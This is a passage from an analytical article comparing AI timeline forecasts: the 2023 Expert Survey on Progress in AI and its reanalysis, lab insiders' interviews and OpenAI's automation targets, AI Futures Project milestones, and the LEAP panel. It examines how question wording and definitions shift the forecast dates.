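The FAOL date of 2843 shows how much the mean depends on respondents who gave probabilities near 0%, and it shouldn't be read as the typical respondent's forecast.

Combining the two questions accounts for a good part of the move from 2047 to 2073. For HLMI alone, the median respondent's forecast reached 50% after 20 years in one answer format and after 40 in the other, so the median of all HLMI forecasts must reach 50% between 2043 and 2063. Adding the FAOL answers therefore accounts for at least ten of the 26 years. At 80%, the median matters more. Adding the later FAOL forecasts should have made the date later than the HLMI date of 2110, but the combined date is 2103.

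Adamczewski rated each of his changes by its effect and by how confident he was that it was an improvement.

| Change | Effect | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of respondents' forecasts | High, on how readers understand the results | Very high |
| Combine tasks and occupations | High, on how readers understand the results | Moderate |
| Take the median | High, on the numbers | Very low |
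| Use curves that match all three answers | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

He is least confident about using the median, the change with the largest effect on how the forecasts are averaged. He chose it mainly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether analysts take the median probability in each year or the median year for each probability. He considers the mean a reasonable alternative. Replacing 2047 with 2073 is therefore not like fixing an arithmetic mistake.

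His most confident recommendation doesn't change any date. The published charts show a narrow band around the average, which readers could mistake for the range of expert opinion. The band shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, and it is narrow because there were many respondents. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for HLMI differed by about three months between people from the two original conferences and people from the venues added in 2023, while the date for FAOL differed by about six years.

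The respondents were much further apart. In the combined data, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. A band containing 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

The survey didn't ask about 2103, so the last of these figures depends partly on curve fitting. Someone who gave the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years never entered a probability above 90%, yet a gamma curve through those answers reaches about 98% by 2103. A reader commenting on *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the reanalysis, took the figure to mean that at least a quarter of the experts were certain of full automation by then, and doubted that such people were experts. Some respondents did enter 100% themselves, so overconfidence may also be part of the explanation.

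AI Impacts announced Adamczewski's reanalysis in December 2024, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and invited others to run their own analyses with his code. According to Adamczewski, the code makes the results reproducible for the first time, because earlier analysts had to run a collection of notebooks by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts planned to use the code for later editions of the survey. The journal version of the 2023 results, published ten months after the reanalysis, kept the gamma curves, the mean and the separate dates for HLMI and FAOL.

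### Should tasks and occupations share a headline?

Adamczewski argues that most people will remember only one number from the survey. If the authors publish two, readers can pick the one that suits them. He looked at 20 articles that cite the survey paper's 2024 preprint, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

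Seven articles are a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. Six of them gave a single date, and if each date had been chosen by coin toss, all six would have been for HLMI less than 2% of the time. This doesn't show that the writers chose the date they liked, though, because the survey paper's abstract mentions HLMI first, and a hurried writer may have stopped reading there.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, still gives 2047 as the survey's result and mentions the 69-year gap only later, among the limitations of expert surveys. There it also defines HLMI as machines doing "most human professions", so a reader can't tell that the gap is between tasks and occupations.

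The case against a combined date is that it may not describe anyone's opinion, since no respondent forecast "all tasks or occupations". If people understood the two questions as different events, 2073 mixes forecasts of both and isn't a good forecast of either. Combining the dates also hides the survey's most important caveat, that a change of wording can move the answer by decades.

The combined date also depends on how much weight each question gets. Far more people answered the HLMI question, which asks about tasks, than the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers until both questions counted equally. If every respondent had counted equally, HLMI would have made up 69% of the answers and the combined date would have been earlier. Weighting the questions equally makes sense if they are two wordings of one question and nobody knows which is better, but it is harder to defend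 if one wording led people to misunderstand what they were forecasting.

Adamczewski answers that the original analysis already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, whose 50% dates for HLMI are 17 years apart, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should object to that too. This is a fair point about consistency, but the case for pooling the two formats is stronger because both use the same definition of the milestone, while HLMI and FAOL are defined differently and are asked after different questions.

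Publishing one combined date also doesn't prevent selective use. The forum post used the reanalysis to argue that experts expect a longer wait than people have heard, which is true only if the comparison is with 2047 rather than 2116. Adamczewski wants the separate results to remain available and advises against reducing the survey to a single year. His preferred short summary gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This conveys the uncertainty, but both dates depend on using the median, the choice he is least sure of.

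Pooling also affects what the range of forecasts means. The range is wide partly because answers depend on the wording, so Adamczewski allows that expert opinion may be unstable rather than divided. Averaging can cancel out errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove a bias that a question's wording causes in everyone who reads it.

Instability can't be the whole explanation, because respondents who saw the same HLMI question in the same fixed-years format still disagreed widely. The middle 70% of them put the chance of HLMI within 20 years anywhere from 4% to 75%.

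## What questions do lab insiders and recent expert panels answer?

Lab insiders, the current and former staff of the companies that build the most capable AI models, have a reputation for expecting automated AI research soon. But their public statements seldom answer a question that ESPAI asked. Interviewers have asked them how automation might unfold, OpenAI has announced targets, and forecasters outside the labs have defined their own milestones. Newer expert panels also use new wordings, and the organizers of one panel had to correct how they reported the answers.

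### Interviews that didn't ask for a date

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at a frontier company (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic) and four had left one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

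Field and colleagues gave participants a broad definition of automation, which covered AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They took their term for such systems, ASARA (AI systems for AI R&D automation), from an article by Eth, who uses it more strictly for systems that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. They chose the broader definition so that participants would describe the future they had in mind, without being led toward a particular one.

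AI could meet the two definitions many years apart. A coding assistant that finds errors in training code contributes to a frontier model, so a participant in 2025 could reasonably have said that ASARA already existed. To meet Eth's definition, AI would also have to replace the people who decide which experiments are worth running.

None of the 14 core questions asks for a year or a probability. One of the first asks how participants expect AI to accelerate AI research "in the coming years", which assumes that it will. Two questions later, the interviewers brought up AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027, and described it to anyone who didn't know it. They then asked about feedback loops and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. If earlier questions can change the dates ESPAI respondents give, the earlier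 questions in these interviews could also have influenced later answers.

A research scientist at a frontier company came closest to giving a dated forecast. The scientist assumed that the length of software task AI completes half of the time would double every four months, and thought that reaching 40 hours might take five more doublings. That would take 20 months, until the spring of 2027. However, a system that completes half of 40-hour programming tasks might still be unable to choose a good research problem.

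A PhD student gave a similarly early date for another piece of research, expecting AI to make pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, significantly more efficient within one or two years. But the student doubted that current language models could come up with paradigm-shifting ideas.

Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while several academics saw major obstacles. Academics also expressed more doubt about explosive growth, but at least two current or former lab staff gave technical reasons to doubt it too. Sixteen transcripts contain such reasons, and at most fourteen of those could have come from the nine academics and the five people from other companies and nonprofits.

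Explosive growth is also a different subject from the date of automation. A researcher could expect machines to do all AI research by 2030 and still think a shortage of computing power would keep progress steady. The closest ESPAI question, about the feedback argument, doesn't call for a date either.

These interviews can't show how common any view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. All three methods favor people interested in the subject, while few of ESPAI's respondents had thought extensively about the timing of advanced AI.

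Field worked out the themes alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions for the charts. The counts seem to depend on such choices. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, but in the main text, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep research-capable models internal.

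Two earlier interview studies covered different questions. Owen's 2024 interviews with eight researchers were about the separate tasks in AI research and when machines might do them, which is closer to ESPAI's research-task questions than to its question about the whole occupation. Field and colleagues also describe a study in which Leibowich and colleagues asked five researchers to imagine that AI research was already fully automated and consider what might then slow progress. The researchers' answers therefore contain no forecast of when automation will arrive.

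### OpenAI's targets

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on a livestream that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, added that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The job title is ambiguous because "AI researcher" means a person who studies AI in ESPAI but an AI that does research in OpenAI's goal.

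Both of OpenAI's dates were targets, and the company gave no probability of meeting either, although a journalist at The Information called them a "very specific prediction". A forecaster who gives a median date thinks the event has an even chance of happening by then. But a company can announce a target it expects to miss, because an ambitious date may still help to motivate staff and attract investors.

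On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". This is a judgement about a current system. The company defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It doesn't specify how many such tasks the system must complete, or how reliably.

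The intern still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's definition allows human direction, so these findings are consistent with its announcement. The same system would not meet ESPAI's definition, which requires "unaided" machines.

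The goal for March 2028 is less clearly defined. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that can "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions. The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Neither description requires the system to outperform a human researcher or cost less than one. OpenAI could therefore meet its target without making the occupation of AI researcher automatable as ESPAI defines it.

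The target could also be delayed because a company decides to wait, a possibility that ESPAI tells respondents to ignore. OpenAI promises to slow or stop development if it finds an unacceptable safety risk, and in the summer of 2026 it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

Small changes in wording can make OpenAI's figures sound more impressive. Kahn reported that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked. OpenAI's figure was 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort", which measures how long the agents ran, in units of eight hours, whether or not their work was useful.

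### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, work outside the labs, although one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. They usually define milestones by imagining which workers a company would choose to keep.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarizes one milestone, Automated Coder, as the "full automation of coding". The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

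One of those two descriptions can be true when the other is false. Suppose AI writes nine-tenths of a company's code and engineers write the rest. The company might rather lose the engineers than the AI, even though coding would not be fully automated.

The milestone is also hard to connect to anything measurable. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they don't know how long a task an AI would have to complete to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any length would be enough. They prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up a company's engineers, a factor they call uplift, and how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, this quantity is 0.5, and one doubling later the engineers are twice as fast. They extend this trend until it reaches the speedup they expect from an Automated Coder.

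The milestone closest to ESPAI's AI-researcher question is Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In April 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined it as a system that matches the best human AI researcher, works faster, and costs little enough for a company to run many copies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

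SAR is harder than ESPAI's milestone in one way, because the machines must compete with the world's best researchers, while ESPAI mentions only "human workers". It may also be easier, because SAR's human team has no AI tools, while ESPAI doesn't specify whether its human workers have them. Both milestones cover all of a researcher's work, including choosing what to study.

In that November 2026 update, all the authors forecast that SAR will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately causes a substantial slowdown in development. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The condition matters because the authors want companies to pause or slow down. If companies did so and SAR arrived in 2035, the 2027 forecast would not have been wrong.

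Much of the change came from a report by the evaluator METR on the current speed of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

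The forecasters then extrapolated in several ways. A version of their main model adjusted to match METR's estimate gave a median date of February 2027 for SAR. Extrapolating from people's reports of how much AI increases their productivity gave mid-2028, though the forecasters warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic. These dates come from models and their own judgement, so any difference from ESPAI could be due to the method or newer evidence as well as the wording.

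The same update gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. The authors describe TED-AI in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work and in another as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Readers might not treat these descriptions as equivalent, given the gap between ESPAI's answers about tasks and about occupations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, not about whether TED-AI will follow. Systems excellent at AI research might still be held back by a lack of data from other fields. He also summarizes the TED-AI forecast as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, but the AI Futures Project had used "superintelligence" for something more demanding, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

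In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's report put "full" recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, perhaps less than a year away. Within a few weeks, forecasts of three different milestones had drawn on METR's estimate of how fast one company was working.

### A disputed question about 2030

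The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with good track records. In the first round, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Like ESPAI's questions, LEAP's was about capability, not adoption. AI counted as having a capability if it was about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more than the professional's salary.

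Panelists then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching" the general level of progress. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

The problem is that the share of people who will choose a scenario isn't the probability of that scenario. Consider three panelists:

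- Ines expects progress to be moderate but hard to classify, and thinks 23% of the panel will call it rapid. She answers 23%, although she may be certain that progress will not be rapid.
- Omar sees a 23% chance of progress so obviously rapid that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. He averages the two possibilities and answers 23%.
- Lea believes the same as Omar but reports the most likely outcome, so she answers 0%.

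Only Omar's answer equals his probability of rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025) raised this objection in November 2025 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and compared the answers to an election forecast. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be far higher than 55%. Bouchard also complained that the institute left out the words "best matching" when it reported the results. A world can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the other two without matching it in every detail.

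One of the report's authors agreed to restore "best matching" but defended the use of probabilities, in a reply that they said was not an official position of the institute. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so the institute uses the panel's later verdict as the correct answer in order to score the forecasts and reward accuracy. That is a good reason to ask about the panel, but the institute could have asked for the probability that most panelists would choose each scenario.

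By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed the report and its online announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Earlier versions had presented the same figure as a probability, which panelists had never been asked to give.

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios themselves, and the correction did not address it. Even in the slow scenario, AI can write literature reviews like a capable PhD student, complete about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and control household robots that make coffee. Someone who expected almost no progress had no option that fit better. Bouchard worried that this high starting point would influence panelists' expectations.

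The report's author answered that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The 12-hour tasks that Clark cited in May 2026 give that view some support on software, although METR's test tasks aren't freelance jobs. If slow progress means roughly what AI can already do, the question can't distinguish panelists who expect AI to stall from those who expect modest improvement.

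The two also disagreed about how far to trust answers to a single wording. Bouchard pointed to a 2023 survey by the same institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. The author regarded this as a special difficulty with very small probabilities, separate from the usual effects of question wording. When Bouchard cited ESPAI's 69-year gap, the author replied that it is reasonable to dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent.

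### What LEAP has asked since

LEAP devoted its fourth round, in late 2025, to AI research and development. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights of the round, gives no date for automating that research. Panelists forecast possibly related measures, including coding scores, junior hiring, company valuations and data center growth.

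Such indicators are easier to score, but they can be only loosely connected to automation. The median expert expected people with at most a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies through 2040. Companies might stop hiring juniors because AI does their work or because the economy is weak, and panelists mentioned both kinds of reason. The median expert also expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. That forecast soon looked too cautious, because GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, though a reader pointed out that this score represented only five correct answers out of 15.

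In another pilot study with the same institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten accomplished general forecasters how likely rapid acceleration from automated AI research would be if AI systems achieved certain test results. Such answers can help people interpret future tests, but turning them into a date also requires a forecast of when AI will achieve those results.

LEAP's eighth round, in April and May 2026, came closer to ESPAI by asking about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labor.

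This definition combines tasks with occupations. It is easier to meet than ESPAI's HLMI because it leaves out physical work and some tasks and allows higher costs, but it is harder to meet in that it requires a commercial product. If a lab kept its best system for its own researchers, that system would not count, however good it was. Many of Field and colleagues' participants expected labs to do this.

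Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. They then assumed that this would happen and estimated when, with a median of 2050. The institute's heading mentions a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to mistake for an overall 50% chance by that year. Treating the medians as one person's beliefs gives a lower figure:

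P(agreement by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance would have to be 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. Experts gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the date for an overall chance of 50% at about 2057. The seven-year difference from 2050 is due entirely to the condition.

The same round included a question about METR's tasks, but at a success rate of 80%. In May 2026, METR estimated the best model's task length at that rate to be 3 hours and 6 minutes. Clark's figure of 12 hours, published the same month, was for a success rate of 50%. A headline could therefore accurately describe AI as able to do either "three-hour tasks" or "12-hour tasks".

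### The wordings side by side

The table compares the main milestones with ESPAI's question about AI researchers. Only ESPAI's question explicitly requires the machine to be cheaper than human workers. "Not stated" means the definition doesn't specify either way.

| Milestone and type of statement | What the machine must do | Standard | Human help | Cost | Probability and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
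| ESPAI's AI-researcher question (forecast) | The occupation of AI researcher | Better than human workers | None | Lower than human workers | 50% after 2050 |
| ASARA, broad version (definition for interviews) | Part of the development of frontier models | A meaningful contribution | Not stated | Not stated | None requested |
| ASARA, Eth's version (definition) | The work of any remote R&D worker at leading AI companies | Able to substitute for the worker | Not stated | Not stated | None |
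| OpenAI's research intern (judgement of a current system) | Well-defined research tasks, some lasting a few days | Able to carry them out | Human direction | Not stated | Announced as reached in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's automated researcher (target) | Research on deep learning and alignment | Able to make further progress | Human supervision | Not stated | March 2028, with no probability |
| Automated Coder (forecast) | Software engineering at an AI company | The company would rather keep the AI than its engineers | No human software engineers | Not stated | Kokotajlo in April 2026: 50% by mid-2028 |
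| Superhuman AI Researcher (forecast) | All research at an AI company | Preferable to the world's best researchers without AI | No human researchers | Not stated in the 2026 version | "Likely" in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| TED-AI (forecast) | Virtually all tasks, or all white-collar work | Better than top experts | Not stated | Not stated | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
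| LEAP's rapid scenario (forecast of panelists' choices) | A wide range of work, including research and software | The best match of three scenarios | Varies by ability | No more than a professional's salary | 23% of panelists expected to choose it in 2030 |
| LEAP's AGI (forecast of panelists' agreement) | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Not stated | Up to five times human labor | 80% before 2100 and, if it happens, 50% by 2050 |

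## Can wording explain why lab insiders expect automation sooner than surveyed researchers?

Differences in wording could explain much of the gap between lab insiders' and surveyed researchers' forecasts, but nobody has shown that they do. Testing this would require asking both groups the same questions about when AI research will be automated, and no published survey seems to have done so.

### One forecast, several gaps

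Dated forecasts from inside the labs are rare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in early 2026 some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI companies, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within one to four years, or between 2027 and 2030. The review mainly uses AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Its summary doesn't name the leaders or give a probability, so the comparison below treats 2030, the latest of these dates, as the year by which these forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

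| What the 2023 survey asked about | 50% chance by | Years after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a machine learning paper | 2042 | 12 |
| HLMI (all tasks), fixed-probabilities format | 2040 | 10 |
| HLMI, both formats | 2047 | 17 |
| HLMI, fixed-years format | 2057 | 27 |
| AI researcher | After 2050 | More than 20 |
| FAOL (all occupations) | 2116 | 86 |

A journalist could accurately report that insiders expect automation 10 years sooner than other researchers, or 86 years sooner, depending on which researcher forecast is compared with the insider forecast of 2030. Using an insider forecast of 2027 instead would add only three years to each gap.

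None of these questions matches the insiders' milestone. AGI, as the review defines it, covers most valuable work, while HLMI covers every task, so a consistent person should expect AGI no later than HLMI. Some of the 17-year gap could therefore come from the definitions. The question that Zhang and colleagues asked in 2019, about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, is closer to the review's definition. But it produced a forecast of 2060, which widens the gap from 17 years to 30. That survey is also four years older than the 2023 one, so its timing is a worse match.

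A forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, allows a closer comparison because it gives a probability for a defined milestone. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The survey's date for the occupation of AI researcher is at least 22 years later. The definitions may hide some of the disagreement, because his milestone sets a higher standard of research and he might have given an even earlier date if he had answered the survey's question.

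### How the effects compare in size

The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is the largest wording effect in the survey. Differences between groups of respondents are smaller. For instance, Grace and colleagues found that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Opinion also shifted between the 2022 and 2023 editions, moving the HLMI date 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier.

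These changes are easier to compare as proportions, because a long wait can change by more years than a short one. Between the two editions, the wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93. Both fell by about a third.

| Comparison | Difference in the 50% date | Longer wait divided by shorter wait |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL and HLMI, 2023 | 69 years | 3.9 |
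| Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, HLMI, 2023 | 17 years | 2.0 |
| First degree in North America and in Asia, 2019 | Not reported | 1.6 |
| 2022 and 2023 editions, FAOL | 48 years | 1.5 |
| 2022 and 2023 editions, HLMI | 13 years | 1.5 |
| First degree outside Asia and in Asia, HLMI, 2023 | 11 years | Not reported |
| Academia and industry, 2019 | Not reported | 1.2 (not significant) |

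The two ratios for groups in 2019 come from the regression by Zhang and colleagues. They warn about the number of comparisons, and this warning also applies to the result for education in Asia.

Measured as a ratio, the insiders' gap is larger than the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks. Counting from early 2026, the survey's HLMI date of 2047 is 21 years away and the insiders' date of 2030 is four years away, a ratio of 5.3. The ratio for the wording effect is 3.9, although in years that effect is four times as large as the insiders' gap (69 against 17). A wording effect with a ratio of 3.9 would not explain the whole gap by itself, but it would if combined with a further drop in researchers' forecasts like the one between 2022 and 2023.

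### Industry and academia

If working in industry made people expect automation sooner, the survey might show it, because its respondents include both academics and industry researchers. But Grace and colleagues publish separate results for the two groups only on the effects of AI, where the groups' answers hardly differ. The median industry researcher gave a 12.75% chance that HLMI would be extremely good for humanity, and the median academic gave 10%. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups.

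The only result on dates is indirect. Grace and colleagues looked up the workplaces and other characteristics of 369 randomly chosen respondents and checked whether these were related to their answers about HLMI. Most characteristics were not significantly related, and workplace isn't among the exceptions they name. Only some of the 369 had answered the question about HLMI's timing, so the check could have missed a moderate difference. The anonymized answers are public, but nobody seems to have published the 2023 dates for industry and academia separately.

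In the 2019 survey, academics expected to wait an estimated 19% longer than people in industry for human-level machine intelligence, in a regression that also accounted for answer format and education. The standard error was as large as the effect, so the data are consistent with anything from 16% shorter to 69% longer. If academics expected to wait 41 years, the estimate would put people in industry at about 34 years, with a range of 24 to 49. Even the low end of that range is far longer than the four years that lab leaders gave.

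But most people in industry don't work at a frontier lab. An engineer who improves a shop's product recommendations counts as an industry respondent and may know no more about the newest models than a professor does. The monthly expert survey LEAP has a similar limitation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. It also reports that the median expert expects significantly less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies do.

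Those two findings suggest that a few company leaders may differ from everyone else, and that industry as a whole is not unusual. The evidence for the second point is stronger because the panelists all answered the same questions. Unless the company leaders answered them too, wording could still explain why the leaders seem more optimistic.

### Four explanations for the same gap

A difference in wording can be large enough to explain the gap between the two groups' forecasts without being its cause. Suppose surveyed researchers expect the survey's milestone to take 20 years, while lab staff expect a milestone they worded themselves to take five. At least four sets of beliefs would lead to those two numbers. The waits in this table are invented.

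| Explanation | Researchers, survey's wording | Researchers, labs' wording | Lab staff, survey's wording | Lab staff, labs' wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording alone | 20 years | 5 years | 20 years | 5 years |
| Disagreement alone | 20 years | 20 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Both, with wording affecting the groups equally | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Both, with wording affecting only researchers | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |

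In practice, people compare the outer two columns, which can't show which explanation is right because they are the same in every row. The middle two columns would show this, but getting that data requires asking each group the other group's question.

The size of the disagreement between lab insiders and researchers depends on which question both groups answer. Subtracting the effect of wording among researchers from the gap gives the disagreement on the labs' question only. In the last two rows, switching to the labs' wording shortens the researchers' wait by 10 years, which leaves five years of the 15-year gap. If both groups answer the survey's question instead, they are 10 years apart in the third row and 15 in the fourth.

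Subtraction also works only if wording shifts everyone's forecast by the same number of years. In early 2026, an insider might expect machines to be able to do all tasks within four years. If asking about occupations adds 69 years, as it did in the survey, the insider's date for all occupations would be 2099, but if it multiplies the wait by 3.9, the date would be around 2042. The survey can't show which is more accurate, because nobody knows how its wording effects would apply to people who expect such short waits.

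Insiders might also be less sensitive to wording. Few of the survey's respondents had thought extensively about the timing of human-level AI, while people at companies trying to build it discuss the question constantly. Someone who already has a date in mind has less need to make one up when asked. But insiders could instead be more sensitive, because someone who works with coding agents all day may see a large difference between writing a paper and running a research program, and give very different dates for the two where an outsider would give similar ones.

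### The case for real disagreement

Some survey respondents agree with the insiders. According to Adamczewski's figures, the 15th percentile of answers about HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format was seven years, or 2030. So roughly one respondent in seven gave the insiders' date or an earlier one when asked the same question as everyone else. If labs mostly hire from this group, or change the minds of the people they hire, their staff would expect automation much sooner than the median respondent even if wording had no effect.

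The interviews by Field and colleagues are more direct evidence of a divide, because all 25 participants received the same definitions. Academics were still more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs.

Interviewees who share a definition may still picture different systems. The interviewers defined AI systems for automating AI research broadly, so a lab researcher might picture a system that runs whole projects, while an academic might picture a coding assistant. They could then disagree about whether such systems would cause explosive growth, even if they agreed about what each kind of system would do.

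This reply has less force against the definition of an intelligence explosion, which much more specifically described exponential growth that, past a certain point, no longer needed people. An academic who doubts that this will happen has more in mind than a coding assistant. Seventeen participants also described a similar path toward automated research, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. Many of them therefore had roughly the same development in mind, at least in its early stages.

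The interviews still provide little evidence about dates, which participants didn't have to give, and a few different volunteers could have changed the pattern.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. It observes that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. This suggests that the disagreement is real, but not necessarily that it divides labs from academia. If colleagues at one lab disagree widely, the reported view of insiders depends on which ones a journalist quotes.

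Even if insiders and surveyed researchers really do disagree, that wouldn't show that the insiders are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Forecasters can apparently agree fairly well about the next year's test results and still disagree about how far those results are from replacing human workers.

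### Dates, people and motives

The insiders' forecasts are from 2026 and the survey's are from October 2023, so a later survey might have found a much smaller gap. How much smaller is hard to guess. If the HLMI date had moved another 13 years earlier, as it did between 2022 and 2023, it would be 2034, only four years after the insiders' date. If the wait for HLMI had instead shrunk by another third, to about 16 years from 2026, the date would be 2042 and the gap 12 years. The date might also have barely moved, as between 2016 and 2022. Grace has run a 2024 edition, which could narrow this range, but it is also older than the insiders' forecasts.

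People who work in industry also seem less likely to answer these surveys. In 2023, their share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in 2019, when respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. If industry researchers expect automation sooner, the surveys' dates are later than they would have been if everyone had responded.

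But this bias can't have moved the dates far. Suppose 40% of the people who didn't answer the 2023 survey worked in industry. Industry researchers would then make up about 24% of respondents and about 38% of everyone invited. Correcting the balance would give them an extra 13 percentage points of weight. Even if they expected HLMI 10 years earlier than academics, the average date would move by only about 16 months. The correction wouldn't account for lab staff who don't publish at the survey's venues, because the organizers never invited them.

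Labs may attract people who already expect rapid progress, since someone who thinks automated research is close has a strong reason to join a company working on it. The difference between the groups would then be real, but it wouldn't mean that insiders had learned something about timelines from working at a lab.

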